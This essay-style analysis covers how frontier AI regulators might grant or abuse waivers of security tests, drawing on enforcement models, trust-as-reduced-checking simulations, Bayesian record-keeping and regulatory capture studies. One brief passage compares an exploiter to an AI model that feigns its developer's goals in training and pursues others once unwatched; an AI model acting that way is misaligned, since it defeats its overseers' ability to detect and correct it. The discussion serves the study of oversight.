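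Targeting therefore achieves more compliance than spreading the same budget evenly, but an even spread is a weak baseline. Since the fine in this illustration exceeds the compliance cost, the regulator could permanently select just under 80 percent of the firms, inspect them slightly more than half the time and ignore the rest. Nearly 80 percent of firms would then comply, and nobody would need to keep records.

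Records are more useful when the largest fine is smaller than the cost of complying. If compliance cost 30 instead of 10, a firm that faced only the fine of 20 would violate even if it were inspected every year. Under the two-group scheme, it would still comply while distrusted, because 30 is below the upper threshold of 43.6. A frontier developer could easily be in this position if delaying a release would cost it more than the largest fine.

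A regulator that can impose only small fines can also tolerate violations of one rule in exchange for compliance with another. Heyes gives an example in which complying costs a firm 15 in each of two areas and the largest fine is 10, so the firm violates in both. If the regulator agrees to tolerate one violation in return for compliance in the other area, the firm spends 15 on compliance instead of 20 on fines, and it complies in one area instead of neither. *Regulatory dealing*, a 1999 paper by Heyes and Rickman, suggests that the EPA's tolerance of violations may be such a strategy. An AI regulator might accept late paperwork in exchange for tighter control over who can copy the weights. The Yale Journal on Regulation article warns that an agency may trade away enforcement for things outside the mission that Congress gave it.

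Friesen's own scheme relies even less on good records. She shows that in the cheapest two-group arrangement, the regulator moves firms into the strict group at random, never inspects the lenient group, and releases a firm from the strict group as soon as it passes an inspection. With the illustration's costs and fine, her formulas give the same one-third compliance at an average inspection rate of about 7 percent. Her scheme doesn't work when the regulator wants a high rate of compliance, but targeting by past violations may still work in that case.

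Laboratory evidence suggests that the reward works, though more weakly than theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had 114 students, who typically earned about $13, choose repeatedly between complying and violating under Harrington's rules. In one setting, compliance cost more than the expected fine in the strict group. When the researchers raised the chance of leaving that group from 10 to 90 percent, violations there fell from 49 to 37 percent. The model predicted a fall from 100 percent to zero.

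Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Neither assumption is likely to hold for frontier developers. A regulator may have little idea how much a month's delay would cost one of them.

### When one breach is too many

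All the violations in the illustration occur in the trusted group. The students behaved in much the same way. When they were in the lightly inspected group, they violated between 73 and 93 percent of the time in the settings where the model predicted violation. Harrington's scheme uses leniency as an incentive, so firms comply under strict inspection partly to return to the lightly inspected group, where they can stop complying.

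The developer with three clean years earned that record while outsiders tested it every year. If it complied because of the tests, dropping them would remove its reason to comply.

Some firms are more honest than Harrington's model assumes. In the model, a trusted firm is one that inspectors have not caught lately, so its record is no evidence of its character. Heyes cites good evidence that some firms report honestly even when nobody forces them to, and a developer whose staff care about security may protect its weights without any inspection. Waiving a check on that developer does little harm. But its record may look the same as that of a calculating firm under close inspection, or of a firm that nobody has examined properly. Heyes also cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, that only 3 percent of the sites officially in full compliance with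 air pollution limits really were. Officials counted a site as compliant unless they had shown otherwise.

A regulator can accept some violations if the harm builds up gradually and stops when the violation stops. A plant that exceeds its emission limit for a tenth of the year may do roughly a tenth of the damage of one that exceeds it all year. Model weights are different, because a thief who copies them once has them for good, even if the regulator then moves the developer to the distrusted group.

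If each year of lax protection in the illustration carried a 5 percent chance of theft, the chance of a theft before inspectors caught the firm and restored its defences would be about one in three. The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why an average rate of compliance is the wrong target for a duty of this kind.

Friesen finds that targeting "provides no advantage" if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. A firm that always complies never enters the distrusted group, so only the expected fine it faces while trusted gives it a reason to comply. In the illustration, the regulator would have to inspect trusted firms half the time, as it would without any groups, or raise the fine from 20 to 100. Friesen expects regulators to aim for full compliance where violations put the public at high risk, as with toxic substances, and the same reasoning applies to the weights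 of a model that could help an attacker cause mass harm. Larger fines would help only to a limited extent, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Leniency is easier to defend when a breach would do little damage and be easy to fix, as with the format of a quarterly report or the deadline for staff training. Even then, a clean record may not be the best basis for it. Garvie and Keeler (1994) found that an efficient regulator would usually devote more of its resources to firms with higher compliance costs. For frontier AI, this would mean watching a developer most closely when a rival is about to overtake it, even if its record is clean. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes that regulators also consider whether a firm has adopted better technology. A developer could then earn lighter checks by installing stronger protection, which an inspector can verify today.

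### The cost of compliance

Regulation can be expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. It also cites estimates that in nuclear power, where builders must document the quality of ordinary materials, the extra requirements account for 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel. Firms also lose the value of whatever else they would have done with the money and time. Some commentators fear that heavy regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China in AI.

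These costs are a weaker reason to excuse a frontier developer than to excuse a small firm. Training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when policymakers first proposed it in 2023, so any firm above the threshold could afford auditors. For a developer that wants to skip its penetration test, a delay of several weeks matters much more than the tester's fee.

O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect future AI systems to make many compliance tasks cheaper. They call this automated compliance. Their examples are testing models for flaws, monitoring for security incidents, transparency reports, staff training and correspondence with regulators. They also think AI could in principle do much of the work of strong cybersecurity, except for tasks that need a physical presence, such as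 guarding a data centre. They do not claim that compliance costs will vanish.

If they are right, a waiver granted because a duty is expensive today could remain in force after compliance becomes cheap. Their alternative is an "automatability trigger", under which a duty takes effect only once AI can bring the cost of complying below a set level. This treats every developer alike and gives none a reason to lobby for special treatment. But the duty doesn't protect the public until it takes effect, and the models that make compliance cheap may also be more dangerous if stolen.

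Cheaper compliance would be a stronger reason to inspect a firm less often than to weaken its requirements. In the illustration, a trusted firm violates because compliance costs 10 and the expected fine is 2. If automation cut the cost of compliance below 2, the firm would comply even if inspectors visited one year in ten. But automation has to reduce the burden that tempts the firm to violate, which for a frontier developer may be delay. Software that writes a security report in minutes does little to reduce the temptation to skip a test that holds up a release for weeks.

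Automation could also weaken the evidence that regulators receive. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that proper use of automated compliance tools could count as evidence of compliance. But if a developer's own model tests the network, writes the report and answers the regulator's questions, the result is still self-attestation unless someone independent has checked the tools. O'Keefe and Frazier also say that automated compliance works best when regulators responsibly automate their own oversight. A regulator that did so could check more firms with the same staff, and would have less need to rely on reputation when choosing which firms to inspect.

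## How can a good reputation lead to weaker oversight over time?

Once a regulator starts checking a trusted developer less often, it may continue to do so for years after the developer's security gets worse, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. In Harrington's model, leniency is a fixed rule that firms know in advance. In a real agency, officials' beliefs about a firm and their ability to check it change over time. Researchers have modelled several steps in this process and documented one at NASA, but the others are still conjecture.

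### Trust as less frequent checking

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as checking less often what a partner has done. Trust can then be measured without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. This definition also separates trust from cooperation, which earlier models often treated as the same thing.

In the model, two players meet repeatedly, 50 times on average in most of the runs. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects, which means taking advantage of the other. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. To find out what the partner did, a player has to check, which lowers the player's own payoff by 0.25 in many of the runs.

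Each player follows one of five strategies. Some always cooperate and some always defect, so neither kind ever checks its partner's moves. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to check every round. A trusting player starts the same way, but once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold θ, the trusting player cooperates automatically and checks each round only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, the trusting player returns to tit-for-tat permanently. Finally, an exploiter cooperates until it reaches the threshold and defects in every round afterward.

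Perret and colleagues modeled a population of 100 players who use these strategies and tend to copy whoever earns more. They compared how much cooperation there was with and without the trusting players and exploiters.

Trust helped most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Adding the trusting players and exploiters raised cooperation at every checking cost the researchers tried, because trusting players kept some protection against defectors without paying to check every round. The effect was small in two milder games: the Snowdrift game, where a player does better to cooperate if the partner defects, and the Stag Hunt, where a player does better to cooperate if the partner does too.

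Trust also kept honest mistakes from ending cooperation. When a tit-for-tat player punishes a mistake, the partner may retaliate, and the two can keep punishing each other for many rounds. A trusting player often doesn't notice the mistake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust raised cooperation the most when players made mistakes in 2 to 3 percent of rounds. This benefit is less relevant to security, because an overlooked mistake in the model affects only one round, while an overlooked hole in a developer's network stays open until somebody finds it.

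When Perret and colleagues increased trust by cutting p from 0.25 to 0.04, cooperation rose in the two milder games but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma. How often a regulator should check a trusted developer therefore depends partly on how much the developer gains by cutting corners. A developer has commercial reasons of its own to protect weights that were expensive to produce, which makes its situation more like the milder games. But if it is racing a rival to release a model, and outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a theft, its situation is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

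### What rarer checks cost

The payoffs in the model include a formula for how long an exploiter gets away with it. If the players meet for r rounds, the expected number of rounds in which an exploiter takes advantage of a trusting player is:

[1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] / p

With 50 rounds and a threshold of 3, there are 47 rounds in which the exploiter can defect.

| In the 47 rounds after the threshold | p = 0.25 | p = 0.04 |
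|---|---|---|
| Expected checks on an honest party | 11.75 | 1.88 |
| Cost of those checks at 0.25 each | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| Expected rounds of exploitation | 4.0 | 21.3 |
| Chance that an exploiter is never caught | Almost none | 15% |

Suppose a regulator must choose between these two checking rates for parties it already trusts, and that it suspends an exploiter as soon as a check catches it. The lower rate saves the regulator about 2.5 on each honest party but allows each exploiter about 17 more bad rounds. If each bad round causes a harm of 1, the lower rate is worthwhile only if fewer than about 12 percent of the trusted parties are exploiters. If each bad round causes a harm of 100, the limit falls to about 0.14 percent, or one party in 700.

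At most ten American firms are at the frontier, so one exploiter would be at least 10 percent of them. No amount of experience with so few firms could show a regulator that the true rate of exploiters was below one in 700. The regulator would need other reasons to be almost certain that each developer was not an exploiter.

Requiring a longer record before granting trust barely changes the result. If the threshold rises from 3 to 10, an exploiter facing the lower rate of checks still gets about 20 bad rounds instead of 21. A higher threshold may deter impatient exploiters, but one that is willing to wait still earns trust and then faces the same infrequent checks.

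This illustration goes beyond what Perret and colleagues modelled. Their players are equals who can both cheat, whereas a regulator and a firm have different powers and aims. Their trusting player also doesn't suspend anyone. They fixed θ and p in advance and did not let players regain lost trust. They point out that letting players regain it could attract exploiters, although an exploiter would have to behave well for a long time before cheating again.

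The exploiter could also be an AI system. Perret and colleagues compare their exploiter to a model that appears to share its developer's goals during training but pursues different ones once nobody is watching closely. If a regulator rarely checks a developer, and the developer rarely checks its model, such a model could go unnoticed for even longer.

### Why regulators stop looking when firms behave

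In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues built an earlier model in which regulators have interests of their own. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. All three groups copy the choices that earn the most.

In the basic version, regulators always did better by not enforcing, no matter how severe the punishment for unsafe developers was, because enforcement had a cost and brought them nothing in return. Alalawi and colleagues then gave regulators a reward for catching unsafe developers, and under some starting conditions this produced a cycle. While many developers were unsafe, regulators earned rewards by enforcing the rules, so developers switched to safe systems. With nobody left to catch, regulators stopped enforcing, and unsafe developers returned.

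The regulators in this cycle stop enforcing because enforcement no longer benefits them, without forming any belief about a developer's character. A real agency could face the same problem if legislators judged it by the number of violations it found. If its inspections worked and firms complied, it would find few violations, and its budget might shrink.

Alalawi and colleagues also tried letting users refuse AI systems when the regulator had a reputation for not enforcing. Regulators then kept enforcing when enforcement cost them 0.5, but not when it cost 5, more than the 4 they earned from each adoption. The remedy depends on users knowing which regulators enforce, and few customers of a frontier developer could find out whether anyone had tested its security this year. It also depends on regulators earning money from each adoption, which public agencies do not normally do.

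*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, applies the idea of trust as reduced monitoring to users and AI developers. In its model, some users always adopt AI, some never do, and some check every round. Others check every round until they have seen three good rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. A last group gives up on a developer after three bad rounds and then checks only occasionally whether it has improved. Regulators make no choices in this model, and unsafe developers face a fixed penalty.

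The analysis found three stable long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, adopt unsafe AI, or adopt safe AI. The last is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of being safe.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated a case in which the penalty was too small, at 0.1 against a safety cost of 0.5. When checks had a low cost, users' vigilance was enough to make developers act safely. When a check cost 0.5, developers' conduct repeatedly improved and worsened. Users stopped checking when they saw developers behaving safely, some developers then switched to unsafe systems, and vigilant users became common again. When a check cost 1, most users at first adopted AI without checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed.

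In further simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying others. A small share of users who kept checking occasionally was enough to discourage unsafe developers, until checking became so expensive that those users stopped. Occasional checks might likewise give a regulator much of the benefit of constant inspection, as long as they never stop altogether.

Each developer in this model is either always safe or always unsafe, so none of them earns trust in order to exploit it. The results therefore support only the claim that good conduct leads people to check less and that worse conduct can follow. Like the other models here, this one shows that ordinary incentives can produce this pattern, but the researchers chose its numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how often the pattern occurs.

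### A record without checks

When a regulator waives a test, the developer's file shows no violation for that year, just as it would if the developer had passed. Officials who later read the file may count the year as clean. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, this is a mistake, because the file would show no violation from the waived test whether or not the developer would have passed it.

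Suppose an official is 80 percent confident that a developer's security is sound, and that a yearly test detects unsound security 60 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A developer with unsound security has a 40 percent chance of passing each test and a 6.4 percent chance of passing three in a row. After three clean tests, the official's confidence should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.064), or about 98 percent.

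If the regulator waives all three tests, the developer's file will contain no violations whether or not the developer is sound. The clean file is therefore no evidence either way, and the official should still be 80 percent confident.

| Last three years | Violations on file | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean tests | None | 98% |
| One clean test, two waived | None | 91% |
| Three waived | None | 80% |

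An official who mistook the middle record for three clean tests would estimate a 1.6 percent chance that the developer was unsound, when the chance was really 9.1 percent. That official might then grant the next waiver because of the previous two.

In practice, a year without a test can provide a little information, because some thefts become known anyway. If an unsound developer had a 5 percent chance each year of a publicly known breach, three years without one would raise the official's confidence in the developer from 80 to 82 percent. RAND observes that skilled intruders usually go unnoticed for years, which is a reason not to expect a much larger increase.

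Records also go out of date. Suppose the developer passes three annual tests and the regulator waives the next three. In each waived year, a sound developer has a 10 percent chance of becoming unsound, perhaps because it has moved to a new data centre or lost its best security staff. If nothing else changes, the official's confidence should fall from 98 to about 72 percent, which is lower than before the first test, even though the file shows six years without a violation. The percentages are invented, but the argument works with others as long as a developer's security can get worse without anyone outside noticing.

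*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) proves a related result about an inspector and a firm that are each unsure about the other. A clean audit makes the inspector more confident that the firm always complies, while a missed audit leaves the inspector's belief about the firm unchanged. But the firm learns from a missed audit that the inspector may lack the capacity to carry one out.

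In the paper's numerical example, an inspector with adequate capacity who makes a full effort audits the firm in 80 percent of periods, and one with too little capacity audits it in 2 percent. If the firm thinks it is equally likely to face either inspector, it puts the chance of an audit at 41 percent. One missed audit should reduce that to about 15 percent, and a second to about 5 percent. A firm that considered only its immediate gains would start to violate once the chance fell below 22 percent. A firm with a lot to lose later might comply for longer, because in this model the relationship ends when an audit detects a violation.

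Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap, in which the inspector tries as hard as possible but the firm violates because it no longer expects an audit. It is hard to say how quickly the trap would begin. For fairly patient players, the proof guarantees it only after 575 missed audits in a row, but Lukyanov stresses that it could begin much sooner. A clean audit can break the pattern because it shows the firm that the inspector can still act.

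A formal waiver weakens oversight faster than missed audits do, because the developer knows that no test is coming this year. The developer still has to guess whether the regulator will test it next year.

Lukyanov's analysis also gives a reason to be careful about long clean records. Violators are more likely to escape detection when their inspectors lack capacity, so a growing share of the remaining violators have such inspectors. Honest firms remain too, and the overall share of violators may fall. But a long run without findings could still mean either that the firm is good or that nobody capable has inspected it, and an official can tell the difference only if the file shows which audits took place.

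### How long a clean inspection should count

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) worked out when a regulator should next inspect a firm that has passed an inspection. In their model, the firm's quality changes at random between high and low, but effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Inspections are expensive but reveal the firm's true quality, and the regulator wants the firm to make a full effort at all times.

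The best policy starts with what Varas and colleagues call a "holiday", a fixed period after an inspection when the regulator doesn't inspect the firm because there is little new to learn. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, at a constant rate. If the regulator cares only about keeping firms honest, there is no holiday and all inspections are random, since a firm that knows the date can neglect quality until shortly beforehand. If it mainly wants information and firms need little encouragement to maintain quality, it should inspect on fixed dates.

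In this scheme, the length of the inspection holiday depends on the result of the last inspection, so a firm with ten clean inspections in a row gets the same holiday as a firm with one. This is because the scheme assumes that firms differ only in their current quality. If some firms were reliably better than others, a longer record would be worth more. The value of a developer's long record therefore depends on how lasting its security is. A careful security team may be fairly permanent, but models and data centres change.

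The formula for random inspections shows how much this matters. Let r be the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ the speed at which quality changes, and k the cost of effort compared with the income from a perfect reputation. To keep the firm working hard, the regulator has to inspect at a yearly rate of (r + λ)q / (1 − q), where q = k(r + λ)/λ. If r is 0.05 and both λ and k are 0.5, inspections average one every 18 months. If quality changes twice as fast, the average interval falls to about 10 months. Inspections on fixed dates would have to be more frequent, at least every 13 months in the slower case and every 7 in the faster one. These inputs are hypothetical, but the results show why a regulator might inspect an AI developer whose systems change quickly more often than a firm whose systems rarely change, even if their records are equally good.

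Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, reach a different conclusion about surprise inspections. In their model, the firm can admit that it is not complying, and the regulator achieves the highest possible compliance by inspecting at predictable times and suspending inspections while the firm is reporting a fault. Still, a good record does not end inspections in either paper.

Varas and colleagues assume that the regulator can commit to its policy in advance. This is a strong assumption, because the regulator must keep inspecting even when every firm looks sound and the money seems wasted. They suggest that a regulator could commit by writing inspections into regulation, as the US aviation authority does by requiring an aircraft inspection every 12 months. An official who can waive inspections is not committed in this way unless the law limits that power. Without such a limit,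 the official could extend the inspection holiday one year at a time, with a sensible reason for each extension.

### From one waiver to a habit

A waiver for one developer can easily become a precedent for others. If the regulator lets one firm skip its penetration test after three clean years, a rival with a similar record will ask for the same treatment, and officials will need a reason to refuse. The industry is so small that a few such waivers could cover every developer. The first firm can also ask for a renewal the next year on the grounds that nothing went wrong, even though nobody checked. Renewing is easier for officials, who would have to justify several weeks of delay if they reinstated the test but would see no harm from the waiver unless a theft came to light. How far such precedents would spread in frontier AI is conjecture, since few regulators have yet had a mandatory security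 test to waive.

Testers may also lose the skill to check a developer, since they learn how to attack a company's network partly by doing it. After three years of waivers, the developer will have replaced much of its equipment, and some of the testers who knew the old system will have left. Restarting the tests would then be slower and more expensive than continuing them would have been.

This is also conjecture, because Lukyanov assumes that an inspector's capacity never changes, and Bashir and colleagues set the cost of checking themselves. But if waivers do raise that cost, the simulations by Bashir and colleagues suggest that safe conduct could break down, since it survived only when the cost was low.

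There is better evidence that people get used to departures from a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket because the rubber seals in a joint failed. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to such seals that the design did not allow for. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and the engineers analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. NASA eventually placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then repeatedly waived it.

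Vaughan concluded that the managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Her account is detailed, but it concerns a single organisation, which was judging its own launches rather than regulating an outside company.

A regulator could get used to a developer's faults in much the same way. Suppose a developer reports that 40 employees have access to its weights without needing it, and the regulator accepts this. If no one discovers a theft, 60 such employees the following year may seem like a small increase on an acceptable number, even though the rule still allows none. NASA's engineers could at least examine the seals on recovered boosters after a flight. A regulator that has waived its tests has nothing comparable to examine, and copying model weights doesn't change them.

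## When is a waiver a sign of regulatory capture?

A waiver is a sign of regulatory capture when a developer obtained it by deliberately steering the regulator away from the public interest. NASA's drift before the Challenger disaster was different because, by Vaughan's account, it happened in good faith. A waiver obtained through capture and one granted by honest mistake can look identical from outside, since in both cases the developer skips a test and saves several weeks. Theories of capture explain how firms gain such influence and why the power to grant waivers case by case gives them an opportunity to do so.

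### Why a firm might prefer a waiver to a repeal

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but the idea is now closely identified with him. In his account, an industry gives a political party votes and money in return for subsidies, protection from new rivals, restrictions on substitutes or fixed prices. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to make the matter worth studying.

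Waiving a penetration test divides gains and losses in a similar way. The developer releases its product several weeks earlier, while each member of the public bears a small share of a risk most people never hear about. Stigler was writing mostly about laws and industry-wide rules, which need the support of a legislature or a commission, whereas a waiver may need the approval of only one official.

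Stigler also explained that American oil refiners sought import quotas, even though a cash subsidy would have cost the public less, because they would have had to share the subsidy with every new refiner. Similarly, a developer racing a rival may prefer a waiver to the repeal of a test, because repeal would save the rival just as many weeks. If a developer says that a test is pointless for everyone but asks only for its own release to skip it, an official should consider whether the developer is seeking an advantage over its rivals.

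Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser in states where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The pattern fits the interests of farmers and railways, but it doesn't prove that either group brought about the limits.

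Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence of capture. Both states limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Protecting roads doesn't explain the difference, because the damage a truck does to a road doesn't depend on how many stations it serves. Outsiders can check a waiver the same way, by asking whether its terms follow from the regulator's stated reason.

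### What an official's silence is worth

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled an agency that may know more about a firm than Congress does. Congress pays the firm without knowing how efficient it is, so an efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient and keep the extra money. The agency sometimes finds evidence of the firm's true efficiency. It can hide this evidence but can't forge it, and the firm is willing to share its gains with an agency that hides it.

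Congress can reward the agency for reporting what it finds, but the reward has to exceed whatever the firm would offer the agency to stay silent. Congress therefore also reduces what the firm gains from the agency's silence by offering a contract that is less profitable to an efficient firm, even though this weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole also found that a firm has more power over the agency when it wants information hidden than when it wants information revealed.

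A penetration test produces information that a developer may want hidden. Waiving the test keeps that information from ever existing, whereas suppressing a bad result leaves a document that someone may find later. It would be hard to reward officials enough to resist a developer's offers. If a month's delay costs a developer $50 million, it could offer an official a future job that pays an extra $1 million, which is only 2 percent of the cost of the delay but several years' salary for most officials. It may be easier to limit what officials can waive, for example by letting them shorten a test but not cancel it.

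This is an argument for less discretion, and critics of American airline regulation made it more plainly. According to Stigler, the Civil Aeronautics Board did not let a single new major airline start between its creation in 1938 and 1971. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes a Justice Department official who told the Senate in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion to favour the firms they regulated.

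Less discretion also has a drawback, because an official who cannot waive an obsolete test has to apply it. Carpenter and Moss doubt that formal models like Laffont and Tirole's apply to many of the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

### Officials who see the matter as the firm does

A firm can influence an official who would never take a bribe or trade a decision for a job. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Kwak calls this influence cultural capture, because it works through assumptions that officials and firms share but seldom state.

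Experiments show that people can favour others for arbitrary reasons. In one study, members of a Swiss military training programme trusted people from their own platoon more than people from other platoons, although the army had assigned platoons at random. In another, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the researchers had assigned the label more or less at random.

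Suppose the official who considers our developer's request once worked in the same laboratory as the developer's head of security, who is now famous in the field and earns five times as much as the official. The official may accept this person's assurance that a new data centre is safe, but would have asked a stranger for evidence. The official's opinion of the developer doesn't matter much when a test is mandatory, but if the official can waive the test, whether anyone checks the data centre can depend on that opinion.

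Kwak applies the idea to American financial regulators before the 2008 crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they needed. In return, it gained new oversight powers, which it hardly used. People also often moved between regulatory and lobbying jobs during their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

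None of this proves that cultural capture caused the regulators' decisions. Many of the policies had plausible public justifications at the time, and a bad outcome doesn't show that a decision was bad when officials made it. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that the effect is very hard to identify. Researchers have no good data, for instance, on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

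### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to challenge;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

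Showing that a firm benefited from a waiver, or had a motive to seek it, isn't enough to show capture. Firms can also benefit from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence, or from a policy that serves the public too. Under a definition of capture that requires a repeated pattern, one waiver is at most part of the evidence.

Even airline regulation, which they consider the American case closest to full proof, falls short of this standard. They say that evidence of the airlines' own part in it is still hard to find.

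Regulatory capture can be strong or weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from having it. A regime that tests every developer's network but lets one favoured firm skip a year would probably be weakly captured at worst.

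Waivers fit what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get regulators to weaken rules or enforce them less. Abolishing the rule in response would make little sense, because it would give the firms even more of the deregulation they wanted.

### The same request, captured and not captured

In the case of the developer that has passed three annual penetration tests and asks to skip the fourth, the public interest comes from the law's purpose, which is that someone independent should know a powerful model's weights are safe from criminal syndicates and insiders before the model is released. A critic could dispute this account of the public interest, for example by arguing that a faster release would serve the public better.

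In the first version, the developer's security staff warn executives that the new data centre has serious gaps and would probably fail a security test. The executives hide the warning from the regulator and say that the firm's record makes another test unnecessary. Their lawyers supply a draft justification for the waiver. An executive also mentions to the official in charge that the firm will soon need a head of government relations. The regulator's engineers recommend going ahead with the test, but the official overrules them, copies the lawyers' reasoning and requires nothing in the test's place. The same thing happens before the next two releases.

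This is capture. The regulator has given up independent knowledge of the developer's security and received nothing in exchange, so policy has shifted away from the public interest. The executives knew what they were doing, and the copied reasoning and the engineers' advice suggest that their efforts changed the decision. The favour was also repeated, so it is a pattern rather than a single suspicious act.

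In the second version, the developer makes the same request and lobbies just as hard. The regulator's contractors are busy with a break-in at another company, so the official waives the usual test for this release only. A government team instead spends ten days testing the new data centre and every other route to the weights. The official publishes the reasons and reinstates the usual test next year. The developer gets its waiver and saves several weeks, but this is not capture because the public keeps equivalent protection.

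The second version becomes harder to judge if the official requires no substitute because they misread a file with two waived years as three clean tests. The developer made its request honestly and believes its systems are secure. Policy has shifted away from the public interest, but Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because the developer did not knowingly push it there. The public faces the same risk as if the official had granted the waiver corruptly, so a regulator has good reason to correct an unsound waiver without first proving capture.

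Intent is also the hardest part of the standard to prove when a waiver results from capture. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower could expose. The revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, needs no such agreement, because an official can see which former colleagues the developer hired, and the developer can see which officials were lenient.

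Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some cases of capture, but they think false accusations are more common. They apply the same standard to cultural capture, so a waiver granted because an official admires a developer may be unwise, but it isn't capture if the developer made no deliberate effort to encourage that admiration.

### Nursing-home inspectors and the revolving door

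A study of Australian nursing-home inspectors tested whether people's careers explain how strictly they regulate. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, compared the inspectors' attitudes with their past jobs, their ambitions and their actual enforcement of the rules. (Braithwaite is also a co-author of *Responsive Regulation*.)

They found three distinct forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with nursing homes' problems in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers of nursing homes tended to be less tough on enforcement. Those who hoped for a future job in the industry tended to show more of the other two forms, but having worked there before made no such difference.

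However, neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on an inspector's situation and is not a fixed trait brought from an old job. They considered restrictions on movement between regulator and industry a flawed policy.

For AI, this suggests that an official's past employment at a developer is weak evidence that a waiver is corrupt. Job talks held while the official is considering the waiver are more worrying. But nursing home inspectors dealt with many homes and made many decisions, each of modest value to the firm. A frontier AI regulator would deal with a handful of very rich companies, and one senior official might decide a waiver worth millions, so ambition might influence that official more than it did the inspectors.

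Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. A regulator can therefore become softer even if none of its staff change their minds. If a frontier AI regulator lost its toughest testers this way, a larger share of the people judging waiver requests would be inclined to grant them.

Other research on the revolving door reaches no simple conclusion. The economist Dal Bó reviewed the evidence in 2006, along with research on how governments select regulators, which appears to affect the regulators' decisions. If so, it may matter who appoints the official with the power to waive, and not only where that official used to work. Reiss (2012) treats the effect of close ties between regulators and industry as an empirical question, because such ties can help the public as well as harm it.

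### Evidence from the AI industry

Research on AI companies has mostly examined how they influence policy, and little of it addresses whether they have captured a regulator. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with experts about industry influence on American policy for general-purpose AI, and counted how many raised each channel of influence.

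| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Arguing for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Control over what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials' deference to prestigious people or firms | 7 |
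| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave some goals too much weight.

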